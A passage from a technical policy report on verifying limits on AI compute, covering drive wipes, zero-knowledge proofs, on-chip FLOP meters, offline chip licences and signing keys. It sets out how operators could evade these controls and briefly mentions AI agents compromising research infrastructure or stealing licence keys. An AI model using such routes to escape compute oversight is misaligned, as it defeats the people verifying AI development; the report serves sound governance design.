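Disks are the slowest part of the system to wipe. Filling a 1 TB drive took about 95 minutes, so filling the 15 TB in a GB200 system, one drive after another, would take about 24 hours. This figure is extrapolated from a single drive, though discussion of Plan A has treated it as the result of a test on a full rack. It is also uncertain how much data would survive a wipe. Amodo Design expects less than 1 GiB if the machine runs a minimal operating system. On a more pessimistic reading of its estimates, over 100 TB would survive in a rack, mostly in spare storage inside the drives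 that an operator could reach by altering the drives' firmware.

One way to shorten these times is to take the drives out of the racks, which would bring the time back to about 43 minutes. The machines would then reload approved weights from a separate store after each wipe. Another option is to send random data into the racks from servers that the verifier controls. Amodo Design calculates that filling a rack's 500 TB over a standard 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours, and the faster backend connections might reduce this to minutes.

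A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3 percent of a machine's working time. With bandwidth also limited to 10 MB/s, a rack could send out at most 864 GB between wipes, less than one uncompressed update of a trillion-weight model. Wiping every six hours would reduce that to about 216 GB but take up 12 percent of the working time.

Small experiments would mostly survive wipes. At 10 MB/s, an operator could save the 15 GB state of a GPT-2-sized model in 25 minutes and reload it after the wipe. Wipes therefore need to work alongside taps and replay, which would show 15 GB leaving the rack that no declared job would have produced.

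### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything else about it. The operator would commit to a model by giving the verifier a hash of its weights. For any output the verifier selected, the operator would then prove that this model had produced it from the recorded input, without revealing the weights. The verifier would get much of the assurance of replay, and neither side would have to trust the other's replay machines.

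The difficulty is the cost. In one set of experiments with very small models, proving a single output token took over a million times as long as generating it. Most discussions stop there, and Plan A too regards the method as impractical for now. But proofs can be requested after the fact, for a random sample. If an operator set aside 0.1 percent of its compute for proofs, it could prove:

0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10^−9

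or one token in a billion. By the same formula as for replay, an operator that faked a billion tokens would have a 63 percent chance of being caught. With the 100-billion-weight model used above, skipping the real work for those tokens would free 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fifth of what a 10^21 FLOP experiment needs.

Specialists in these proofs have objected that each one must cover all the text before the token, which for 10,000 tokens could multiply the computation needed by another 10,000. Defenders of sampling answer that the operator could publish hashes of the key-value cache as it went along, so that each proof covered only the latest step. This seems reasonable, but it would let a cheating operator hide more data. Each false step could contain about 30 kilobytes of invented cache data, so a billion steps would contain 30 TB, enough to hold the full training state of a trillion-weight model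 if the operator can move the data between racks. Sampling makes the amount of computation manageable, but it probably has to be combined with tight bandwidth limits. Proof software has also had errors that let people prove false statements.

Researchers are trying to reduce the computation each proof requires. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the operator commit to a record of the whole computation and then prove only a sample of its parts, for models of up to 70 billion weights. The proof covers a standardised version of the calculation, so it does not establish that the original run on the chips took place. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks even fewer points in such a record. It relies on different models leaving very different records, and one of its guarantees covers only an operator that swaps in another model from a specified class.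 Peigné and colleagues (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that nothing fundamental prevents such proofs for frontier training either, and list thirteen unsolved problems.

### What an inference-only rule leaves out

Even if these methods worked perfectly and every monitored chip ran only approved models with fixed weights, AI agents on those chips could still think about AI research. If an agent invented a better training method and an auditor replayed the session, the output would match the original and the session would pass.

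MIRI therefore treats limits on research as a separate problem from limits on training. Taps could help with both, because they preserve a record of what the agents read and wrote. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists checking how people use approved models as one goal of such a system. Those checks would bring back all the difficulties of screening content.

The rule would still slow research, because most new ideas need a training run to test them, but agents could save those ideas until someone had unmonitored chips to test them on.

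## Counting computation on the chip

Equipment outside the chip can reveal much more about what kind of work a cluster does than about how much work it does. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter alone only weakly limits how much computation a dishonest operator could hide, because the energy each operation uses depends on settings the operator controls. Compute metering instead keeps a tamper-resistant count of operations on the chip itself. This count could replace the self-reported figures behind today's FLOP thresholds, and a cap on experiment compute would be hard to enforce without it.

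### What the meter counts

A chip's circuits register simple events, such as clock cycles and executed instructions, and engineers calculate FLOP from them. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI workloads on small devices, used this formula:

FLOP = additions + multiplications + 2 × fused multiply-adds

A fused multiply-add does a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, so it counts as two operations. But most of the arithmetic in AI runs on tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. For tensor-core instructions, *Pagoda* multiplied the measured instruction count by 2,048, a figure that applies to one generation of Nvidia chips. A meter therefore needs a separate conversion factor for each chip design.

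Counting clock cycles is simpler, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes doing so in firmware. However, the clock keeps running while a chip waits for data, so cycles give only an upper limit on the work done. A verifier who assumed that an H100 always ran at its peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s would credit a chip that averaged 4 × 10^14 with about two and a half times the work it did. A meter could also record memory traffic, data sent between chips, or energy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking several of these at once, so that an operator would have to falsify all of them consistently.

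The choice also depends on how an agreement sets its threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes can be a total in FLOP or a speed in FLOP/s. A verifier can estimate a cluster's maximum speed by counting its chips, but checking a limit on the total requires a record of how much the chips ran.

That record has to reach the verifier intact. Existing counters typically report averages over short intervals, so the meter must add them up and store the total in memory that survives a power cut and that the operator cannot roll back. O'Gara and colleagues propose that the chip sign each reading with its own key. As with attestation, the signature shows which chip sent the number but doesn't show that the number is right. Like telemetry from an operator's own machines, the count also needs a tamper-resistant path and attested monitoring firmware. Kimpson and colleagues point out that neither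 exists yet.

### Three places to put a meter

The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters that data centres already rely on to find inefficient jobs. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe how Nvidia does this across its own large clusters with just two readings:

share of peak FLOP/s ≈ tensor-core activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

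Tensor-core activity is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working. If it is 50 percent and the clock runs at 80 percent of its maximum, an H100 is delivering 40 percent of its peak, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. In controlled tests, this estimate came within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding, the extra zeros that chips add to fill out a block of numbers.

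Across 608 real training jobs, the estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the figures calculated by the training software. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software's figures. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54 percent of peak use when the counters showed 26 percent, because its formula did not fit the model's design. A developer who used such a formula in a report to a regulator could unintentionally misstate the figure by a factor of two.

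Nvidia built this measure for owners who want accurate numbers. Ansari considers repurposed counters the weakest design against a dishonest operator, because they are accessible through firmware and exist for debugging. Nvidia's measure also ignores the chip's ordinary cores, which on an H100 do about one-sixteenth as much arithmetic per cycle. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP takes eight H100s about 3.6 days. It might take 58 days on the ordinary cores, but Nvidia's measure would not count it, so a meter for governance would have to cover both kinds of core.

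Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation the block authorises. When the allowance runs out, the block stops performing a small but essential function, such as routing data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

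Repeating the block many times strengthens this design, because an attacker would have to disable most of the copies without damaging the circuits beside them. That could take thousands of microscopic edits per chip. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add defences against voltage glitches and against attackers who infer secrets from power use. The blocks would be enough to enforce a quota, but they would provide a poor record of what the chip did. Each counts only the operations it controls and loses its allowance when the power goes off, so the verifier mainly learns how much work it has licensed.

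*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the most ambitious design, FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip, its memory and a separate security processor inside one protected enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the chip passes through the security processor, which later papers call the guarantee processor. This processor's design would be open source so that rival governments could examine it for hidden flaws.

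The guarantee processor still needs a count of computation from inside the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* assumes that this count could come from performance counters, a scan of the code, or an estimate based on power. The processor would protect the count, combine it with counts from other chips and, ideally, check it by recomputing samples of the work. It would need roughly 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power to keep up with one of that chip's 192 processing units.

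Ansari notes that one processor in one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks but creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much routing all the data through it would reduce performance. The survey suggests using existing counters where operators cooperate and using guarantee processors for international verification. This seems sensible, although Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole as still needing research and development.

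### Following FLOP from chip to chip

Adding up the meters gives a total for the cluster. A threshold on training runs needs the total for one model, which may depend on work by thousands of chips. *Technical Options* describes how guarantee processors could track every FLOP that might have contributed to a piece of data:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
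2. The guarantee processor creates a new session ID for its chip and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log, which lists each contributing session and its count.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. For a session already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, and the total is correctly 3,000.

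Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. When a model leaves the cluster, a signed copy of the log can go with it. If somebody later combines two models, an auditor can see which sessions appear in both logs and count those sessions only once.

An operator might try to erase this history by exporting a half-trained model and loading it into a new session as outside data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would record a hash of any large amount of incoming data. It would accept the data only if an auditor had inspected it, or had seen the same hash a set time earlier. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, *Technical Options* calculates that reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might be enough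 to stop separate clusters from secretly training one model in parallel. Small amounts of outside data could enter freely, but the log would tally them.

The method can miss computation that leads to no message. In reinforcement learning, for example, a chip might generate thousands of failed attempts and discard them all. The count for the model that the successful attempts helped to train would not include that computation.

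### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

A signed count is no more reliable than the hardware that produced it. O'Gara and colleagues call protection tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat it. Tamper-evident protection lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it. Hardware can also respond to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys.

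For a company, tamper evidence is probably enough. A company that cheats wants to avoid being caught, and any employee it involves might report it. *Technical Options* therefore expects a cheating company to rely on a few trusted people and to alter only as many chips as it could plausibly report as lost. But larger conspiracies happen. Dozens of Volkswagen employees worked on the changes that let the company cheat on emissions tests.

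A state could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the hardware, and might even have helped to design or manufacture it. But as long as the state wants to appear compliant, it also has to avoid leaving evidence of tampering. Baker and colleagues therefore require on-chip verification to rest on secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, and treat tamper-proofing as helpful but optional. The seals would have to be much harder to forge than those used for a company.

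Tamper evidence fails against a state that openly abandons an agreement, because the state no longer cares what inspectors find. To keep enforcing a limit, a meter has to disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the meter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that, when opened, erases the key used to sign the chip's claims and can also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. According to *Technical Options*, states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per chip is unclear.

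Even with perfect seals, random inspections are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If a company altered the meters on 100 of its 1,024 chips, inspecting 30 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it altered only eight, the chance would fall to about 21 percent, and inspectors would have to examine about 256 chips to raise it to 90 percent. Eight chips could run about eight experiments of 10^21 FLOP each in a month.

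Enclosures also have to allow for cooling and repairs. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the protective barrier. Repairs are a bigger problem, because some would mean opening an enclosure that is supposed to stay shut. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults.

### What a FLOP count misses

Even with an accurate, well-protected meter, a verifier needs other information to interpret the reading, including the number format. According to Kimpson and colleagues, an A100, the predecessor of the H100, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. Nvidia's measure of tensor-core activity is the same in both cases, so the verifier can't convert it into operations without knowing the format. The rule must also state whether integer operations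 count, since FLOP are strictly floating-point operations. Executive Order 14110 counted both integer and floating-point operations.

Sparsity raises a similar problem. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern, so a rule has to specify whether skipped operations count. Models can also be sparse. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs about one-eighteenth as much arithmetic per token as a model that used them all. A meter would correctly record the smaller amount, but that amount would be a poor guide to how the two models compare in ability.

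Kimpson and colleagues distinguish the operations a chip performs from those the model mathematically requires. The two differ partly because of padding. Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2 to 3 percent on average, and at most about 9 percent, for large, well-aligned matrices, but could add more than 50 percent for small matrices. The error may therefore be larger for small research models than for the very large runs that people usually propose to meter. Crashes also add to the count, because the chips have to repeat any work done since the last saved copy.

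Better algorithms cause a more serious problem, because they let developers do more each year under a fixed cap, just as they do under a fixed training threshold. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, regulators would have to cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 1.25 × 10^23 after three years to keep it equally strict. Automated research could make such cuts necessary more often, and the meter doesn't show when they are needed. Tighter caps also affect more people. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds far enough to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

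### One large run or a thousand experiments

Suppose a company runs 1,024 H100s for 30 days at an average of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each:

1,024 × (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 2,592,000 s ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The same total on the meters could come from different workloads, so the verifier needs other evidence to tell which one the company ran. The company might have trained one model on the whole cluster. It might have divided the chips into 128 groups of eight and had each group run eight experiments of 10^21 FLOP in succession, for about a thousand experiments in total. Or it might have used a model with 100 billion weights to generate about five trillion tokens for customers.

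| Evidence | One large run | A thousand experiments | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total on the meters | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Job boundaries | One job of 30 days | About 1,000 jobs of 3.6 days | Many short requests |
| Cluster membership | 1,024 chips working together | 128 groups of eight | Groups that each hold a copy of the model |
| Attested code | A training program | Many similar training programs | A serving program with fixed weights |

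Job boundaries show when each job started and ended, and whether it began with weights from an earlier job. Without a record of the starting weights, a company could present one large run as a series of small experiments. FlexHEG's log would reveal this, but it could also make separate experiments look connected. A new session starts only when the chips restart, so if a group ran all eight of its experiments without restarting them, the log for the last one would show the total for all eight, 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

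Guarantee processors can establish which chips belong to a cluster because they control the encryption between chips. Before a job starts, each one receives a list of the chips it may communicate with and shares its keys only with those. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might still pass weight updates between supposedly separate groups. Attested code then identifies each program as training or inference, if somebody has reviewed the code.

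With all this evidence, a verifier could usually tell the three cases apart, but research by AI agents makes this harder. An agent uses the results of many experiments to write the next one. If the agent runs on metered chips, its log includes the FLOP from every experiment it reads about, and so does the log of every experiment it designs. Before long, an experiment of 10^21 FLOP could appear to depend on most of the cluster's 10^24. In a sense it does, but the thousand experiments would then look like one large run. A rule could exclude messages too small to contain a model's weights, but it would also exclude test scores and short pieces of code, which make up much of what research produces.

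### When the total is enough

A cap on total computation works when the purpose of the computation doesn't matter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a FLOP quota and automatically stopping or severely slowing the chip once the quota runs out. This would suit chips that an agreement requires to be nearly idle, or a general pause that covers every use. The total can also rule out a large run without any information about individual jobs. If every chip in a cluster has a reliable meter and the meters record a combined 10^24 FLOP in a month, nobody used those chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP that month.

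A cap could also limit research if the company kept all its experiments on a separate cluster. A monthly cap of 10^23 FLOP on the 1,024 chips would allow at most a hundred experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, and the verifier wouldn't have to identify any of them. But the verifier would need some assurance that the company wasn't running more experiments on the chips that serve its customers.

The meter's accuracy limits how tight such a cap could be. If the meters consistently read two percentage points of peak speed too low, about 5 × 10^22 FLOP would go uncounted in a month of continuous running, enough for about fifty experiments. That error would be about fifty times the monthly allowance of 10^21 FLOP in Barnett's example.

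## Licences that expire unless renewed

Under offline licensing, a chip works until it reaches a metered quota or a set date, and then needs a newly signed licence. An authority, which could be a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of states, can stop the chip without contacting it by not renewing the licence. This matters because, as Petrie points out, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie calls the arrangement a deadman's switch, like the pedal that stops a train when the driver's foot comes off it.

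### How a renewal works

With the method that best prevents an owner from reusing a licence, a renewal has four steps:

1. The chip generates a new random number, or nonce. The owner passes the nonce to the authority over the internet, by satellite or on a storage device that somebody carries.
2. If the authority agrees to renew, it writes a short message that names the chip, the nonce, the quota and, in some versions, an expiry date. It signs the message with a private key that only it holds.
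3. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key and checks that the nonce is its own latest one. It then adds the quota to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until another licence arrives.

The nonce ties each licence to one request. Petrie considers a million chips, each with a thousand security blocks that renew twice a day for five years, which would take about 3.7 trillion licences. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any previous nonce is about 1 in 10^26.

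Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives each licence a serial number instead, and the chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than the last one it used. The authority can then send several licences ahead of time. The paper's example licence lets one named chip run for 10^15 clock cycles, or a little over six days on an H100 running at about 1.8 billion cycles per second.

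An expiry date requires a clock that the owner cannot set back. A quota of clock cycles achieves nearly the same result with only a counter, because the chip uses up cycles whenever it is on, even if it is idle.

### Counters, firmware and keys

The counter has to be secure because an owner who could restore it to an earlier state could use one licence forever. Signing the record of used licences doesn't prevent this, because the owner could restore an old record with its genuine signature. The firmware design would therefore record each licence in eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but not repair. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last five years only if each licence lasted about 18 days, and daily licences would need more than 1,800 fuses over the same period. The alternative is to require a fresh nonce every time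 the chip starts, which removes the need for a permanent record but makes every restart depend on the authority.

Owners could also use firmware to get round the licence. A chip will run any firmware that its manufacturer has signed, including versions from before licensing existed. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. Somebody has to raise the number on each chip, and the authority would want a signed report confirming it. Even then, a flaw in a single released version could let owners bypass the licence on every chip that had not been updated past it, and owners who wanted to do so would have a good reason not to update. Nvidia's documentation lists secure boot and rollback protection among the H100's features. Petrie infers that the chip has the protected memory that licensing needs, but not how much of it is free.

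The scheme also depends on keeping two private keys secret. Anyone who obtains the authority's key can renew any licence, and anyone who obtains the manufacturer's firmware key can install firmware that never checks for a licence.

### Proposals from CNAS, RAND and Petrie

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed "operating licences" for high-performance data-centre chips. Each chip would contain a hardened security module that blocked it from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current. Checking the firmware as well as the licence reduces the problem of owners staying on old firmware, since a chip with a known flaw would stop working until its owner installed the fix. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to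 build this.

Much of the technology already exists commercially. Intel, for example, sells licences that unlock extra functions on processors its customers have already bought. But CNAS warned that commercial versions are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, which any company or state has to the chips it owns.

A RAND working paper from the same year divided licensing into the licence, the meter and a throttling action, a division O'Gara and colleagues also use. The throttling action takes effect when the quota runs out, and it can be milder than a shutdown. It might slow the whole chip or restrict only one function, such as memory transfers.

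RAND also proposed the "fixed set", which limits the chips that can exchange data at high speed to a predetermined group. A buyer could then use each group but could not join many of them into one large training cluster. In the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, fixed sets are meant to prevent unauthorised training, while licences are meant to enforce limits on who uses a chip or where. Because a fixed set needs no renewals, its owner doesn't depend on an issuer, but nobody can withdraw permission later. O'Gara and colleagues list replacing a broken chip in a set as an open problem. A fixed set would still allow some research, since eight H100s are enough for an experiment of 10^21 FLOP.

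In 2024, Petrie tried to design the simplest firmware licence that could work soon on chips like the H100. It can only enable or disable a chip. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. An owner could still attack the hardware by interfering with the meter or the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie argues for using the design anyway, because such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

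The embedded security blocks of 2025 are meant to withstand more. Petrie mainly wants them to resist a secret billion-dollar project outside any government and, more ambitiously, a state that openly tries to unlock its chips. The blocks hold no secret for an attacker to extract, since checking a signature takes only the public key. However, they would have to be part of a new chip design. Petrie recommends combining several kinds of block in case one has an unknown weakness.

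One kind of licence uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must include the 50 that the nonce selects. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of the secret. An attacker would then have to guess around 25 bits for each forged licence, which would take about a year at one attempt per second. The scheme would protect against a breakthrough in code-breaking, but not against the theft of the authority's list of secrets.

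### What a refused operator can still compute

When an authority refuses to renew, the chips keep working until they have used up what they already have. The most that the operator can still compute is:

exposure = number of chips × unspent quota per chip

For 100,000 chips running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, with a full 30-day quota, this gives:

100,000 × (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 2,592,000 s ≈ 10^26 FLOP

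That is ten times the European Union's threshold for a model that poses systemic risk. Shorter quotas reduce the exposure in proportion:

| Quota per chip | Exposure of 100,000 chips | Equivalent in experiments of 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | About 104,000 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | About 24,000 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | About 3,500 |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | About 140 |

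These figures assume that the refusal comes just after every chip has renewed. If renewals are spread evenly over the period, the exposure is about half as large. Keeping the worst case under 10^25 FLOP would require a quota of just under three days, which seems practical. Keeping it under 10^21 FLOP, enough for a single experiment, would require a quota of 25 seconds. Licences can therefore prevent an operator from completing a very large training run after a refusal, but they still allow a lot of small-scale research.

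The exposure could be larger than the table indicates. If the quota is in clock cycles, an operator that tuned its software to run near an H100's peak could get about two and a half times as much computation from the same quota. The firmware design also lets a chip store several licences so that work isn't interrupted, and an owner with three spare monthly licences for each chip could compute four times as much after a refusal. Petrie suggests that regulators demand a signed report that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Nonces prevent owners from saving licences for later, but the authority still has to limit how often it tops up a running chip.

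The exposure ends sooner if somebody cuts the power, because a chip in either of Petrie's designs loses its remaining allowance when it switches off. Officials who can enter a data centre could therefore enforce a refusal within minutes, and chips with security blocks would stay off after the officials left, until the authority signed new licences. The long exposures apply mainly to operators whom officials cannot reach.

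### The cost of short licences

A short quota limits what an operator can do after the authority refuses to renew its licence, but it also limits how long an honest operator can keep working during an outage. The chip can't distinguish the two cases, because no licence arrives in either. A quota long enough for honest operators to work through a two-day network failure also gives a refused operator two more days. The authority can't solve this by sending a signed order to stop, since an operator that wants to continue won't deliver the order to its chips.

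Petrie recommends that licences remain valid for days, so that operators have time to restore communications or bring licences in by another route. O'Gara and colleagues treat the right length as an open question.

Short licence periods also make the signing key harder to protect. If each chip had a thousand security blocks and each block needed its own signature, renewing 100,000 chips twice a day would take about 2,300 signatures per second, and renewing them hourly would take about 28,000. Servers could produce that many, but the key would have to be in constant use on networked machines. With monthly licences, an authority could keep the key in a vault and take it out for scheduled signing sessions.

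Renewing a licence also sends data out of the data centre. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that this may worry operators who deliberately isolate their data centres from outside networks. The worry is reasonable, because a leak of that size could reveal a training algorithm.

A wrongful refusal would be expensive too. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, a day's use of 100,000 chips is worth between $3.6 million and $7.2 million. The operator would lose roughly that much for each day its chips were idle, and its customers might lose far more if their businesses relied on the service.

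### Stopping research without stopping customers

All of this applies to a licence that lets a chip run at all. When it lapses, the chip can no longer serve customers or train models. If a company has 60,000 chips serving customers and 40,000 doing research, an authority worried about the research could refuse to renew the licences of only the research chips. But the other 60,000 can do the same work, and the company would need only eight of them for each experiment it continued. To stop the research, the authority would have to shut down the company's products too, or find a way to specify what the serving chips may run.

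A bill before the US Congress avoids part of this difficulty by acting on models. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to throttle or fully shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Such an order would leave a company's chips free for other work, but it would depend on the company obeying. The maximum fine is about three to six times the daily rental value of a 100,000-chip cluster, which should persuade most companies but would do little to deter a foreign state. A lapsed licence works whether or not the operator cooperates. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji) describes shutdown systems at each layer of the technology behind an AI service, of which those in the chip are probably the bluntest.

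A more precise alternative is to approve each workload. Petrie suggests, as future work, licences that permit computation only for particular model weights or approved jobs. A serving chip's licence might contain hashes of one serving program and one set of weights. An authority could then let the research licences lapse while customers' requests continued. This would be much more work than counting down a quota, because the chip has to verify what it is running, with all the difficulties of attestation and code review. Like an inference-only rule, approving each workload would stop the experiments but let research agents keep working.

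The authority would have to approve each experiment on the research chips individually. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, divided into groups of eight that each ran experiments of 10^21 FLOP, would start about 3,500 experiments a day, or one every 25 seconds. Software would have to make nearly all of these decisions, and it would have to check code that agents had written minutes earlier.

Separate quotas for different resources would be a cruder way to distinguish workloads. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a list from the RAND paper that matches each resource a chip uses to the work that needs it. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, indicates that they are training a model together or running one too large for a single chip. A licence that allowed little of this traffic would obstruct large training runs and the serving of the largest models, but not an experiment on one chip. Nvidia set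 a precedent for restricting one kind of work in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its products. Petrie considers this kind of restriction harder than offline licensing, which doesn't have to tell workloads apart.

### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip intended for the Chinese market. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and for "remote shutdown" were mature. A US senator had also introduced a bill in May to require location checks on exported chips. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk and submit proof. In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Outsiders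 have few ways to check this, because Nvidia publishes little about how its chips' security works.

A few days later, Nvidia went further in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which opposed building such functions at all. It argued that a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It prefers monitoring software that customers choose to use.

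Part of this objection doesn't apply to offline licensing. Nvidia was mainly attacking hidden functions that act without the user's knowledge and consent. A licensing scheme can't be hidden from an owner who has to request every renewal, and it doesn't require a remote connection or give anyone access to the data. CNAS (2024) had already argued the previous December that hardware controls include both good and bad designs. Its example of a good one was Apple's Secure Enclave, which checks that a phone or laptop loads only legitimate software and helps deter theft.

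But the Secure Enclave mostly protects the device's owner, while a licence lets someone else switch off the owner's property. Nvidia's comparison with the parking brake is accurate on this point, even if buyers are told about the control. The company also listed uses of its chips, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar. CNAS would use these mechanisms primarily on specialised data-centre chips. That would spare a hospital's scanner, but a lapsed licence could still shut down an AI service that the hospital rents.

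The objection is even stronger for China. If an American agency signs the licences for chips in Chinese data centres, the United States has exactly the power that the Chinese regulator was asking about, and it would keep that power even if the chip's design were open and audited. An open design could reassure Chinese engineers that the chip contained no other hidden functions. Petrie recommends that auditors inspect the final layout, then take apart a sample of manufactured chips and compare them with it.

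### Who holds the signing keys

Theft of the authority's key would be worse than a flaw in any one chip, because the thief could license every chip that accepts the key. The risk is growing as AI models get better at hacking. Agents have already compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. An authority's signing servers would be an obvious target for a company or state that had been refused a licence, or for AI agents working on its behalf.

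Recovering from the theft of a private key could be difficult. Petrie's security blocks have the public key built into the circuit, which prevents an owner from substituting another but also prevents the authority from replacing it. In the firmware design, an update can replace the public key, but an owner who had obtained the stolen private key would have a strong reason not to install the update. Petrie's proposed defences include keeping private keys in specialised hardware that signs messages without revealing the key, and giving each batch of chips a different key so that one theft affects only that batch.

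An attacker might also destroy the keys. Every chip would then stop when its quota ran out, and if the public key was built in, the chips could never start again. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, which reduces the risk of losing a key but creates more places from which one could be stolen.

The main protection against theft is to require several signatures. If a licence needs k signatures from n independent signers, then:

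keys a thief needs = k

refusals that block a renewal = n − k + 1

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* mentions possibly requiring two-thirds of the signers to approve each renewal. With six signers, a thief would need four keys, and three signers together could block a renewal. Requiring all six signatures would be safer against theft but would let any one signer shut down every chip by refusing to sign. The calculation assumes the signers are independent. If all six used the same security hardware, an AI model that found one flaw in it might be able to steal all six keys.

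Multiple signatures also protect operators from an authority that refuses renewals to punish a critic or favour a competitor. They help less when two rival states hold one key each. If a licence needs both signatures, each state can shut down the other's chips. If it needs only one, each can renew its own licences and the scheme restrains neither. A third group of signers could provide the deciding signature, but both states would have to accept that outsiders might side against them.

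Slowing chips rather than stopping them would limit the damage from abuse or error. Cutting chips to 10 percent of their speed would let an operator keep its most important services running while it appealed. However, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would still have about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP per day, enough for roughly 350 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each day. Unlike a quota, the reduced speed would not run out, so refusing to renew a licence would never fully end the research.

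The proposals leave open who should sign the licences. CNAS mentions the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie's firmware paper argues against letting chip manufacturers decide, because they might approve licences to avoid bad publicity. It would still let them deliver the licences from their existing servers. The paper on security blocks leaves the question out of its scope. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds that American lawmakers' proposals for AI kill switches are still unclear about who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

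## What can still be added to chips already in use

Petrie's security blocks and the FlexHEG enclosure would have to go into future chips, but AI companies are already using the chips they own to automate their research. Other controls can work with those chips because they use existing records, software that the owner installs, or equipment that fits around a rack. However, the owner can often easily refuse or remove controls that are simple to add.

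### What each control needs

The table sorts the main controls by what somebody would have to add, with the readiness ratings that Ansari gave them in April 2026.

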